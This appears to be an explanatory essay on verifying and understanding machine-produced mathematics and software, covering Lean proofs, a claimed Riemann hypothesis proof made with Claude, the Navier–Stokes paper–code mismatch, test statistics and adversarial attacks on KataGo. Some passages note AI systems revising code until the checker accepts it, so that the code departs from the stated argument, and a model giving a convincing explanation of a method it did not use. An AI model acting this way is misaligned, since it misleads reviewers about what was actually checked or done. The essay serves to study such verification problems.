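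Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Leonardo de Moura released it in 2015, after earlier work at Microsoft. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes Lean's two levels. A large program called the elaborator translates the shorthand that people or AI systems write into elementary steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks every step, so an error in the elaborator should not lead Lean to accept a false theorem.

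The kernel establishes only that the proof leads to the formal statement, given certain definitions and axioms. A reader still has to check all of these by hand. The Riemann hypothesis is a good example. It concerns the zeta function ζ, whose zeros are closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report a formal statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. In words, it is roughly:

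*If ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.*

Leaving out the negative even numbers is correct, because mathematicians have long known about those zeros. But if somebody accidentally left out every s whose real part is not 1/2, the statement would be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof of it.

An error in a definition can have the same effect. If a file defined ζ as a function that always equals 1, ζ would have no zeros and the hypothesis would hold automatically. Lean's conventions can also surprise a newcomer: for whole numbers from 0 upwards, 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A translator who overlooks such a convention may prove a different conjecture from the one intended.

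Finally, an author can add any assumption to a Lean proof as an axiom, or write the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) points out that this lets people prove results that depend on the Riemann hypothesis before anyone has proved it. A Lean command lists every axiom behind a finished theorem and reveals any "sorry". Ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard axioms, so anything else on the list requires an explanation.

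*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) shows how an author can make these checks easier. AI agents found its proofs and wrote the Lean code. The paper identifies the cited results that the code assumes, links each numbered statement to its formal counterpart, and states that the author personally checked the main definitions and statements.

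### The Riemann hypothesis proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The work had taken about six weeks. He had chosen the general direction, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He released 17,374,215 lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), and did not publish a conventional paper. At one line per second for eight hours a day, reading the code would take about 600 days.

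The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, endorsed by the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the communities as certifying that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct".

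Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have verified in Lean. Xataka applied them to this proof.

**Is the statement right?** Alpöge used Mathlib's existing definition, which other people had written. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked whether the proof could establish other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. A faulty definition would probably have broken at least one of these equivalences.

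Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, a rebuild on an isolated machine with no network connection also matched all of the file's more than 61.5 billion bytes.

Separate comparison tools confirmed that the proof establishes exactly that statement. The five main theorems, which include a more general version of the hypothesis, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

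**Does it exploit a bug in Lean?** Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, including nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Another, lean4lean, at first reached its limit on computing steps in five files, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Mint adds that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

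Using several checkers helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three checkers would accept a false proof once in 1,000 times. If their failures are independent, all three would accept it once in a billion times. If a tenth of each checker's failures come from a flaw they all share, the rate rises to about once in 10,000. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* argues that the proof could be wrong only if all the programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. This holds for the proof steps, but even perfect checkers would miss a mistake in the statement being proved, so people had to check it separately.

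Alpöge had said there was no paper because the argument filled more than 250,000 pages. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he withdrew the figure the following Monday, calling it a joke, and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. This is a reason to treat his other informal remarks with caution, but it doesn't affect the verification, because none of the checks relied on his word.

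As of late November, there is very little doubt that the proof is correct. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct", but said that no human understands it yet. By 22 November, Lean's official kernel had accepted every file separately, but two further runs were unfinished. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the general version covers a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not every function to which mathematicians extend the hypothesis.

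On the same date, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing does not mean that anybody found an error.

A proof's format can greatly affect how long it takes to check. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a rival proof with other mathematicians, a draft of about 900 pages written without AI. They were still working through it after Alpöge's 17 million lines had passed. The shorter draft is far easier to learn from, but people have to fill in and judge every step it leaves out. Making Alpöge's proof short enough to teach is a separate task from checking it.

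### When the paper and the code differ

If a lab publishes both a readable paper and a Lean proof, another risk is that readers will assume the kernel has checked the paper. In September 2026, OpenAI released a claimed proof that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the paper with the accompanying code and found that they did not match.

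They first show how this can happen with a school-level example, the statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, the model found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof, which the kernel accepted. The theorem is true, but the argument the user supplied was still wrong.

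This result is likely whenever acceptance by Lean is the only measure of success. The AI system revises its code until the kernel accepts a proof of the final theorem. The code doesn't have to follow the written argument, and if that argument contains an error, the code must depart from it to be accepted. Similarly, training a network on its outputs alone doesn't determine the method it uses to produce them.

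In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives, using bounds on the derivatives of another function. The paper claims that m + 4 derivatives of the second function are enough, but the closest Lean results need m + 5, so they are weaker than the paper's lemma. In a later estimate involving pressure, the Lean bound depends on an additional quantity and comes from a substantially different argument.

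Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean theorem is correct but make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

That answer fits the evidence and leaves the main result intact. It also means the kernel checked only one of the two proofs, although OpenAI's code repository describes the code as a formalisation of the results in the paper. A mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with m + 4 derivatives cannot rely on Lean for it. Referees have to check the written proof as they would any other.

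Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical language, and that the problem is harder than predicting whether an arbitrary program will stop. This rules out a perfect general translator, but people can still compare a particular paper with its code. AI can help them find possible mismatches. GPT-6 Astra identified each of the two published mismatches in just over three minutes, although the prompts had already directed it to the suspicious passages. The researchers then had to confirm the differences by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

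They could do so because OpenAI had published both documents. On 26 October the company said that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. It kept the 1,147-page proof private and left a committee of five physicists to decide what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Caution about publishing an error is reasonable, but until the proof is public, outsiders have nothing to check and should treat the announcement as a claim, however good OpenAI's record on other problems.

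### The objection that proof is a social process

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October, 162 of which came with machine-checked proofs. They conclude that an unreadable machine proof does not function as a proof.

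The kernel of a proof checker uses whatever definitions it is given, so people have to make sure the definitions are right. This can be difficult. In 1750 Leonhard Euler stated that a solid with flat faces always satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubic hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued for another century before they found a definition that excluded such cases.

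This problem is serious for an obscure conjecture if the same AI system wrote both the definitions and the proof. It is minor for the Riemann hypothesis, because the formal statement is short, specialists had published it beforehand, and Sutherland tested it against equivalent statements. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will never verify truly interesting theorems, but a prover verified the Riemann proof, which they don't discuss, within a day.

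They also ask how the checker itself can be checked. In 1984 Ken Thompson showed that a corrupted compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a machine can run, could secretly insert faults into other software. Lean also depends on a compiler, an operating system and hardware. According to DeMillo and Lipton, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid AI-generated disproof of a well-known conjecture earlier in 2026, and nanoda missed the same error. If so, nanoda's approval adds less assurance to the kernel's than it seems to. A false result in a shared library would be particularly damaging, because a contradiction can be used to prove any statement.

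Defenders reply that cross-checking makes such failures much less likely. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. Human checkers can't always be certain either. Twelve referees spent four years on Hales's sphere-stacking proof and were 99 per cent sure it was correct. Hales responded by having a machine check it, which took from 2003 to 2014.

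DeMillo and Lipton's remaining objection is that even a perfectly checked proof is useless if nobody can read it. Readers learn only that the result has been verified, so a student can't learn a technique from the proof. They are right that people need more than correctness, but an unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still be useful because much existing work depends on the hypothesis. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to work only if a general version of the hypothesis was true. If Alpöge's proof is correct, the guarantee now holds unconditionally, even though nobody can yet explain why.

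A checked proof can also be a starting point for understanding. Fields Medalist Peter Scholze asked for a Lean check of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he still had small doubts about it. According to a presentation by the developers of Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

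That team wrote its own formal proof rather than receiving millions of finished lines. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) argues that mathematics benefits more when people learn Lean and make it their own, and notes that many AI-generated repositories have no clear place in the literature. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) warns that producing proofs is not enough to give a community mathematics it can trust and reuse, because no one can read such large formal projects from end to end.

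The argument about attention is probably DeMillo and Lipton's strongest. An expert who needed two weeks per manuscript would take about 28 years to check all 722. Lean reduces the work for the 162 with formal proofs, since a reader can concentrate on the statements, but people still have to check the other 560. DeMillo and Lipton suggest that a lab choose one result, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions. This would give the lab a reason to choose a result it can defend.

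### What a proof about software leaves out

Lean can also prove theorems about programs. In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO and Anthropic's Claude Code built a compression library in about two months. As *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) explains, the library's main theorem guarantees that compressing any file under one gibibyte (about a billion bytes) and then decompressing it returns the original exactly. Tests could not establish this, because there are far too many possible files to try.

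The theorem still covers only part of what a user needs. A "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it but save no space. The theorem also doesn't cover the software the library runs on. *log who watches the watchers* describes Claude running more than 105 million automated tests on the library in one night, using unusual or malformed inputs. The tests found a memory fault in Lean's runtime and a denial-of-service vulnerability in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. They did not contradict the theorem. A team with a verified program should therefore focus its testing on what the theorem leaves out.

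### Zero failures in 3,000 trials

For most decisions there is no theorem to prove. No formal statement captures "this applicant will repay", so the bank has to test its model on a sample of cases. Suppose the model fails in a proportion p of cases. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a test of n independent trials produces no failures, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p for which the chance of no failures, (1 − p)^n, equals 0.05. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 3,000 trials, the limit is therefore about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, 3,000 trials would pass without a failure only about 5 per cent of the time.

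Even after 3,000 trials without a failure, a payment system that handles 10,000 transactions a day could have a failure rate just under 0.1 per cent and make almost ten errors daily. The team would need three million trials without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the limit from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent.

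The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases the system will handle. Suppose 1 per cent of real cases are of a kind missing from the test, and the system gets half of them wrong. Those cases alone produce a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, five times the supposed limit. Testing 3,000 slightly altered copies of one application also provides little more evidence than testing the original.

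The test also needs a dependable way to recognise failure. If reviewers miss half of all failures, a test that finds none supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.2 per cent. The result applies to only one version of a model. A system that updates every five hours, as Cursor's did, would need nearly 100,000 trials a week to give each of its 33 weekly versions the same test.

### The Go programs that lost to odd strategies

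An opponent makes random testing even less reliable, because the opponent can look for the cases that a random sample misses. KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly through self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and plays better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary, a program whose only objective was to beat KataGo. The adversary eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the adversary.

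Its best-known strategy was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo seemed to misjudge the safety of ring-shaped groups and did not defend them until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

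Suppose KataGo had won all 3,000 test games against top professionals. The calculation above would have put its chance of losing to such players below about 0.1 per cent, and that could have been accurate. But the games would not have shown how KataGo would fare against the adversary, because professionals don't play that way. Self-play had not prepared KataGo for it either, because it rarely produced ring-shaped groups for KataGo to defend.

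KataGo's developer then added examples of the attack to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this repair and two others. One alternated many rounds of attack and retraining, and the other replaced the network with a different type. Some of the repaired programs resisted the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat every repaired program, mostly with variations on the same encircling idea, so the underlying weakness remained.

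When a team repairs a fraud filter or a security system, rerunning the old attack shows only whether that attack still works. The team also needs new attackers who know about the repair and have time to look for a way around it. If they fail, how strongly that supports the repair depends heavily on how hard they tried.

### A checklist by type of domain

The best available check depends on the kind of solution. Some work, such as strategic advice, has no reliable check, so people have to supervise it in other ways.

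| Type of solution | What to check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer with a quick test**, such as factors or a colouring | Run the test with a program that the solver did not write | Whether a better answer exists |
| **Formal proof** | Read the statement, definitions and axioms, rebuild the files on an isolated machine, and use several checkers | Whether the written paper gives the same argument |
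| **Verified software** | Ask which useless programs would also satisfy the theorem, and test everything outside it | Speed, security and faults in the underlying system |
| **Physical design** | Measure several copies under the full range of conditions in which people will use them | Ageing and conditions that nobody tried |
| **Decisions with known outcomes** | Test each version on a fresh random sample, and calculate the limit on its failure rate | Rare or new cases, and outcomes that the decision itself changes |
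| **System with opponents** | Give skilled attackers full access, and bring in new ones after each repair | Attacks that nobody has found |
| **Result kept private** | Ask for the solution, or for a check by people the developer did not choose | Nearly everything |

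## Turning a machine's solution into human knowledge

A machine's solution can pass every check without anyone learning from it. If people can't follow it, they may only need a better explanation, or the solution may depend on more steps or finer judgements than anyone can manage. Researchers can investigate this by rewriting the solution to see how much easier it becomes to follow, or by teaching people from examples and testing them on new problems. Success with either method shows that people can grasp the solution, but failure is much weaker evidence that they can't, because a better rewrite or lesson might still work.

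### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, later published in PNAS) describes the most thorough attempt to teach people a machine's ideas. The researchers looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so it had no human habits to copy.

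The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. Such positions probably require something the program learned late in training. In each, tree search produces a line of play that AlphaZero chooses and others that it rejects. The researchers assumed that a concept explains the choice and corresponds to a direction in the network's internal numbers.

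Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of numbers, z. The layer the team used most has 16,384 of them. A concept vector v assigns a weight to each number, and the weighted sum v·z measures how strongly the concept is present. To find v, the researchers solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every depth t.

Here z⁺ₜ comes from the preferred line after t moves, and z⁻ₜ from a rejected line at the same depth. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it small sets most weights to 0, and the resulting sparse vector is more likely to capture a single idea than a mixture of ideas. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

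Suppose the layer had only three numbers. At one depth, the preferred line gives (3, 1, 4) and the rejected line gives (1, 2, 4). At a later depth, the preferred line gives (2, 5, 1) and the rejected line gives (0, 1, 3). If the preferred line has to score at least 1 point higher each time, the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), because only the first number is higher in the preferred line both times. Without a minimum margin, a vector of zeros would satisfy every comparison.

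The team first tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. On new positions, the vectors were correct in 99 per cent of comparisons for the presence of particular pieces, and in 76 per cent for concepts taken from the chess program Stockfish. Strengthening a strategic concept inside the network could make AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that the network uses the concept when it chooses a move.

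### Two filters

Many of the vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only a single position. To remove those that did not generalise, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student, choosing one that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's positions. They trained the student on some of the concept's positions and tested it on the rest. They also trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to separate learning the concept from getting better at chess in general. This filtering removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

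The second filter was for novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the patterns in each set. A concept passed only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games rebuilt it with less error, however many patterns the team allowed. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. At these rates, 240 of 10,000 candidates would pass the first filter and about 175 would pass both.

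The filter tests for novelty in a narrow sense. It examines human games through AlphaZero's own network, so it can't detect an idea that grandmasters know well but rarely get to play. The grandmasters' opinions are therefore useful. They called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural", but one concept included an idea already familiar from human play, provoking an opponent into a weakening pawn move.

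### Four grandmasters, before and after

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, though the results are anonymous. Each player first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, four per concept. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line of play. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

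| Grandmaster | Before | After | Reported change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | +42 |
| **2** | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | +25 |
| **3** | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | +16 |
| **4** | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | +6 |

Schut and colleagues report percentages, and multiplying these by the number of puzzles gives the counts. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If both sets were equally hard, a difference that large would occur by chance only a few per cent of the time. But the fourth player solved just one more puzzle than before.

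In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster would have chosen immediately. The detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the black king's position and makes a later queen sacrifice work, though it looks like a waste of time. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Another concept involved giving up material for space. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson on this concept but missed it in a different puzzle afterwards, and the researchers concluded that the player had not learned the concept.

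The researchers had compared their student program with one trained on random positions, but the human test had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned only that the right answer in this study tends to look odd, which would help them without teaching them any particular concept.

A stronger test would give the concept examples to 20 players and random positions from AlphaZero's games to another 20, with half of each group doing the two puzzle sets in reverse order. If the first group's score rose from 25 to 50 per cent and the second's from 25 to 40, the concept would account for 10 percentage points of the first group's gain. With 12 puzzles per player, that is close to the smallest difference such a study could reliably detect. Forty grandmasters would be hard to recruit, so the researchers would probably need weaker players.

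Schut and colleagues call their work a first step and claim that top chess players can learn ideas extracted from AlphaZero. They don't claim that the players became stronger in real games, and they didn't test later what the players remembered. The team related the new concepts to familiar ones such as space and king safety, but conveyed them mostly through puzzles and didn't fully put them into words.

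### Go after AlphaGo

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen instead. If those chances were 52 and 55 per cent, the player's move was 3 percentage points worse. By this measure, professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, although this was not a designed experiment.

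The researchers measured originality by looking for moves that had not appeared in earlier games. These moves became more frequent and became associated with better decisions. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues examined 749,190 moves from the years around the 2017 release of a public Go program. They also found that players improved, with the greatest improvement early in the game and among younger players. Players made fewer and smaller errors, and their moves matched the program's suggestions more often.

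There is strong evidence that professionals became better, although nearly all of them gained access to the programs at about the same time, which leaves no group without access for comparison. The evidence that they became more original is weaker, because a move copied from a program counts as new if no human had played it before. The opening, where players improved most, is also the easiest part of the game to memorise. A better measure of originality would count good moves that appear neither in earlier games nor among a program's top suggestions.

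Copying a machine's judgments is also risky. KataGo misjudged ring-shaped groups for years, and a player who learned to judge positions entirely from KataGo could easily have learned the same mistake.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis looked like an extreme case of a solution people couldn't follow. According to HeadTopics, he wrote that it used methods from outside his field that he didn't fully understand. But he also blamed the presentation. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

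Volunteers first tried deleting everything that the final theorems didn't use. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that this removed only about 8 per cent of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. They also found that the final argument takes up 6.6 per cent of the proof, or a little over a million lines. The rest builds tools for it, many of them from established theories that Lean's library Mathlib didn't yet contain. A specialist who knows those theories wouldn't need to read them again.

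Rewriting the proof achieved far more than deleting parts of it. On 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two new versions that they had produced with Claude. According to Techno-Science (2026), the readable version has about 300,000 lines and the compact one 76,000, excluding comments and blank lines. In Sernau's brief description of the method, he replaced definitions with their full contents to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, then packed the result up again. For example, if one file proves a bound for ten cases and a distant file uses only one of them, laying both out together makes the other nine easy to spot and remove. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

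Rewriting the proof is unusually safe because the checker will reject any rewrite that breaks it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version a day later, and his software found no errors. A computer can build the compact version in one or two hours, while the original took 21 hours on a much more powerful machine.

Even so, nobody had yet read either version through. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests that a proof's size relative to a shared library is one obvious measure of how comprehensible it is. That explains why moving standard theory into Mathlib would help. But it can't be the only measure, because the version Sernau's team wrote for readers is about four times as long as the compact one.

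Rubinstein also began to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language, with help from several AI systems. His draft of 22 November has 265 pages. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, a central step still depends on 13 assumptions that the draft does not prove. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes his 15-step outline of the argument, in which a central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In a very simple case of such a conflict, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 but lies between −1,000 and 1,000 has to be 0.

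Two other accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, follow the argument step by step. AI wrote much of both, and no independent mathematician has fully reviewed either. On 29 November, the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to further families of functions. Its proof assumes three outside results as axioms, and people still have to confirm that the code states them correctly. If the extension holds up, the method is already reusable, although nobody can yet teach it in full.

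Rewriting the proof showed that more than 99 per cent of its original lines were unnecessary, so most of what made it look impossible to read was the way it was presented. It is still an open question whether one person can learn what is left.

### Half a page, and an attempt that failed

In October, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It says that the real parts of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros are all below some fixed number less than 1, rather than equal to 1/2. A few weeks later, according to Superinteressante, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had summarised the argument in half a page. He also called OpenAI's papers on the subject horribly written and said any mathematics journal would reject them at once.

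A half-page summary works for specialists who can supply the standard steps themselves, but it isn't a complete proof. It does show that people could readily understand the main idea, which the 49 pages had obscured. The report relies on Radziwiłł's own description, which a reader could test by asking another specialist to reconstruct the proof from the half page.

Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine had less success with a paper that Claude had written on a related problem, and gave up after two hours. "It wasn't human," he said, although he thought the paper had some merit. His experience shows that a qualified reader can give up on a badly written proof before finding out whether the idea is any good. Two hours is far too short to show that people can't understand the proof, since mathematicians often spend weeks on a difficult paper by a colleague.

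### Compression debt

Long proofs cause problems for later work as well as for readers. If six theorems need the same 50-line argument, writing it out each time takes 300 lines. Stating it once as a named lemma takes 50 lines plus one line per use, or 56 in total, and later projects can use the lemma too.

A research paper from late 2026 uses "compression debt" to mean roughly how much of a proof its author has written out in full instead of splitting it into lemmas that others can use. According to Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper, the researchers compared 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects and with 156,127 theorems in Mathlib. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were about twenty times as long and had far more compression debt. In February, Buzzard's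 *sloplib* (2026) had estimated a factor of ten for AI-written Lean proofs.

Both people and agents were less likely to build on theorems with high debt. Debt may not be the reason, because authors may take more care over theorems they expect others to use. Among theorems of the same length, those that agents built on had the same amount of debt as those that people built on. Agents therefore seem to share people's preference for tidy results, even though they don't produce tidy results themselves.

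Other comparisons suggest some caution about the size of the gap. Mathlib is carefully edited, and ordinary human research code doesn't meet its standard either. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) estimates that Mathlib achieves 73 per cent of the compression its proofs allow, while human research code achieves 61 per cent. OpenAI's proofs also achieve a smaller share than Mathlib's. Proof length also varies by subject. In *Lean Census* (2026), proofs of more than 200 tokens make up 26 per cent of Mathlib's proof text overall, but from 0 to 53 per cent in different areas of the library.

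One likely cause is the way agents work. Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, replayed the history of nine human Lean projects and asked three AI agents to take the next step at each point. Between 59 and 92 per cent of the agents' changes to existing definitions involved one with a "sorry", the marker for a missing proof, compared with 19 per cent of people's changes. People were also between 8 and 86 times as likely to remove definitions, and worked more in the densely connected middle of a proof, where a good lemma can serve many later results. An agent that only fills gaps will rarely identify a lemma that several of them need.

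This behaviour is partly a response to the instruction "take the next step". The models came out between December 2025 and February 2026. Claude reorganised the Riemann proof thoroughly when people asked it to. But according to Barlark, routine maintenance shortens human proofs by only a few per cent over several years, while closing a twentyfold gap would require a 95 per cent cut. A lab that wants people to use its proofs should therefore make the rewrite a separate job with its own budget.

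### What surrounds a proof

Even a short, tidy machine proof may lack insight that mathematicians value. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, explained why in a forum thread that Buzzard started (2025, *Discussion*). People who look for a proof try different strategies, compare earlier work and learn from failed attempts. Most of this benefits only them, but some of it affects how they write the proof, such as the order of the argument or the choice of notation. Tao wrote that machine proofs can be completely correct "yet lack the penumbra of additional insight and understanding" that this process creates.

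A rewrite can't easily restore that knowledge. Sernau's version shows which steps were unnecessary, but not which other approaches Claude tried or why they failed. The machine's records may contain some of this information. A few days later, Tao said that the intermediate attempts he had seen while using AlphaEvolve were "in some ways more interesting than the final results". Another participant, Timothy Chow, doubted that publishing every failed attempt would help, because it can make an argument harder to follow. A lab could keep the full record and publish a short account of the main failures.

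Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding has practical value because people who lack it can't work out which questions to ask. Useful answers therefore can't be separated from the reasons behind them. This goes further than DeMillo and Lipton's complaint that a student can't learn a technique from an unreadable proof, since it implies that even somebody who only wants answers will eventually need the explanation.

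Daniel Litt is more hopeful. In an essay discussed in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he imagines a library of every possible proof, so no human could ever write a new one. He thinks mathematicians would be delighted and start reading straight away. "The job now is to try to understand things," he said, so his own job wouldn't change.

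Litt and Tao agree about what matters but describe different situations. Litt's library contains only correct proofs, and its readers have unlimited time. In the real test that prompted his essay, AI models solved up to eight of ten research problems and, by his own account, produced thousands of pages of garbage. Tao is concerned with the people and institutions that must cope with such output. In a 2026 lecture, he divided mathematical work into generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, having the community digest it, and building it into theory and teaching. He said that AI and Lean speed up the first two stages but can't handle the others on their own. Rubinstein's draft suggests that AI can help with explanation, at least while a specialist directs it.

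### What has worked, and at what cost

Specialists can digest a proof very quickly when it uses ideas close to their own. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) describes a case in which five mathematicians took less than a day to produce a digested version of an AI proof, verify it and relate it to earlier work. Even at that speed, each proof takes up to five person-days of expert work, and few fields have five experts available for every new result.

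Other mathematicians ask an AI system for help. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales asks a machine for the new ideas and overall picture in an AI-written paper, then tries to fill in the details himself rather than reading the paper directly. Filling in the details is essential because a model can give a convincing explanation of a method it didn't use, as Claude did when it explained its addition. If Kerr can complete the proof from the explanation, the explanation is sound, whether or not it describes how the machine found the proof.

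Anthropic hasn't published what its rewrite of the Riemann proof cost. An outside user quoted by ITHome said he had finished about 70 per cent of his own shortened version on a 100-dollar ChatGPT plan when Anthropic published. If that is accurate, the computing may be affordable, but nobody has verified his unfinished proof. The method also depends on a checker that can confirm every change. An engineer who simplifies an evolved radio chip has to simulate or build the new design to find out whether it still works.

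Teaching by example needs no written theory, so it suits skills such as judging a chess position or reading a scan. A hospital could choose scans on which its model was right and most doctors were wrong, show them to some of the doctors, and then test all the doctors on new scans. It would have to use the patients' later diagnoses to determine which answers were correct, because scoring doctors by their agreement with the model would also reward them for learning its mistakes.

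In some cases, no method has worked so far. At least one grandmaster failed to learn one of AlphaZero's concepts, and nobody has tested whether people can learn the concepts that the student program couldn't. No one can yet explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end. Princeton's chip designers say people can't really understand the layout of their radio chips. An engineer can therefore copy a chip but has no rule to apply to the next design.

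## Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors

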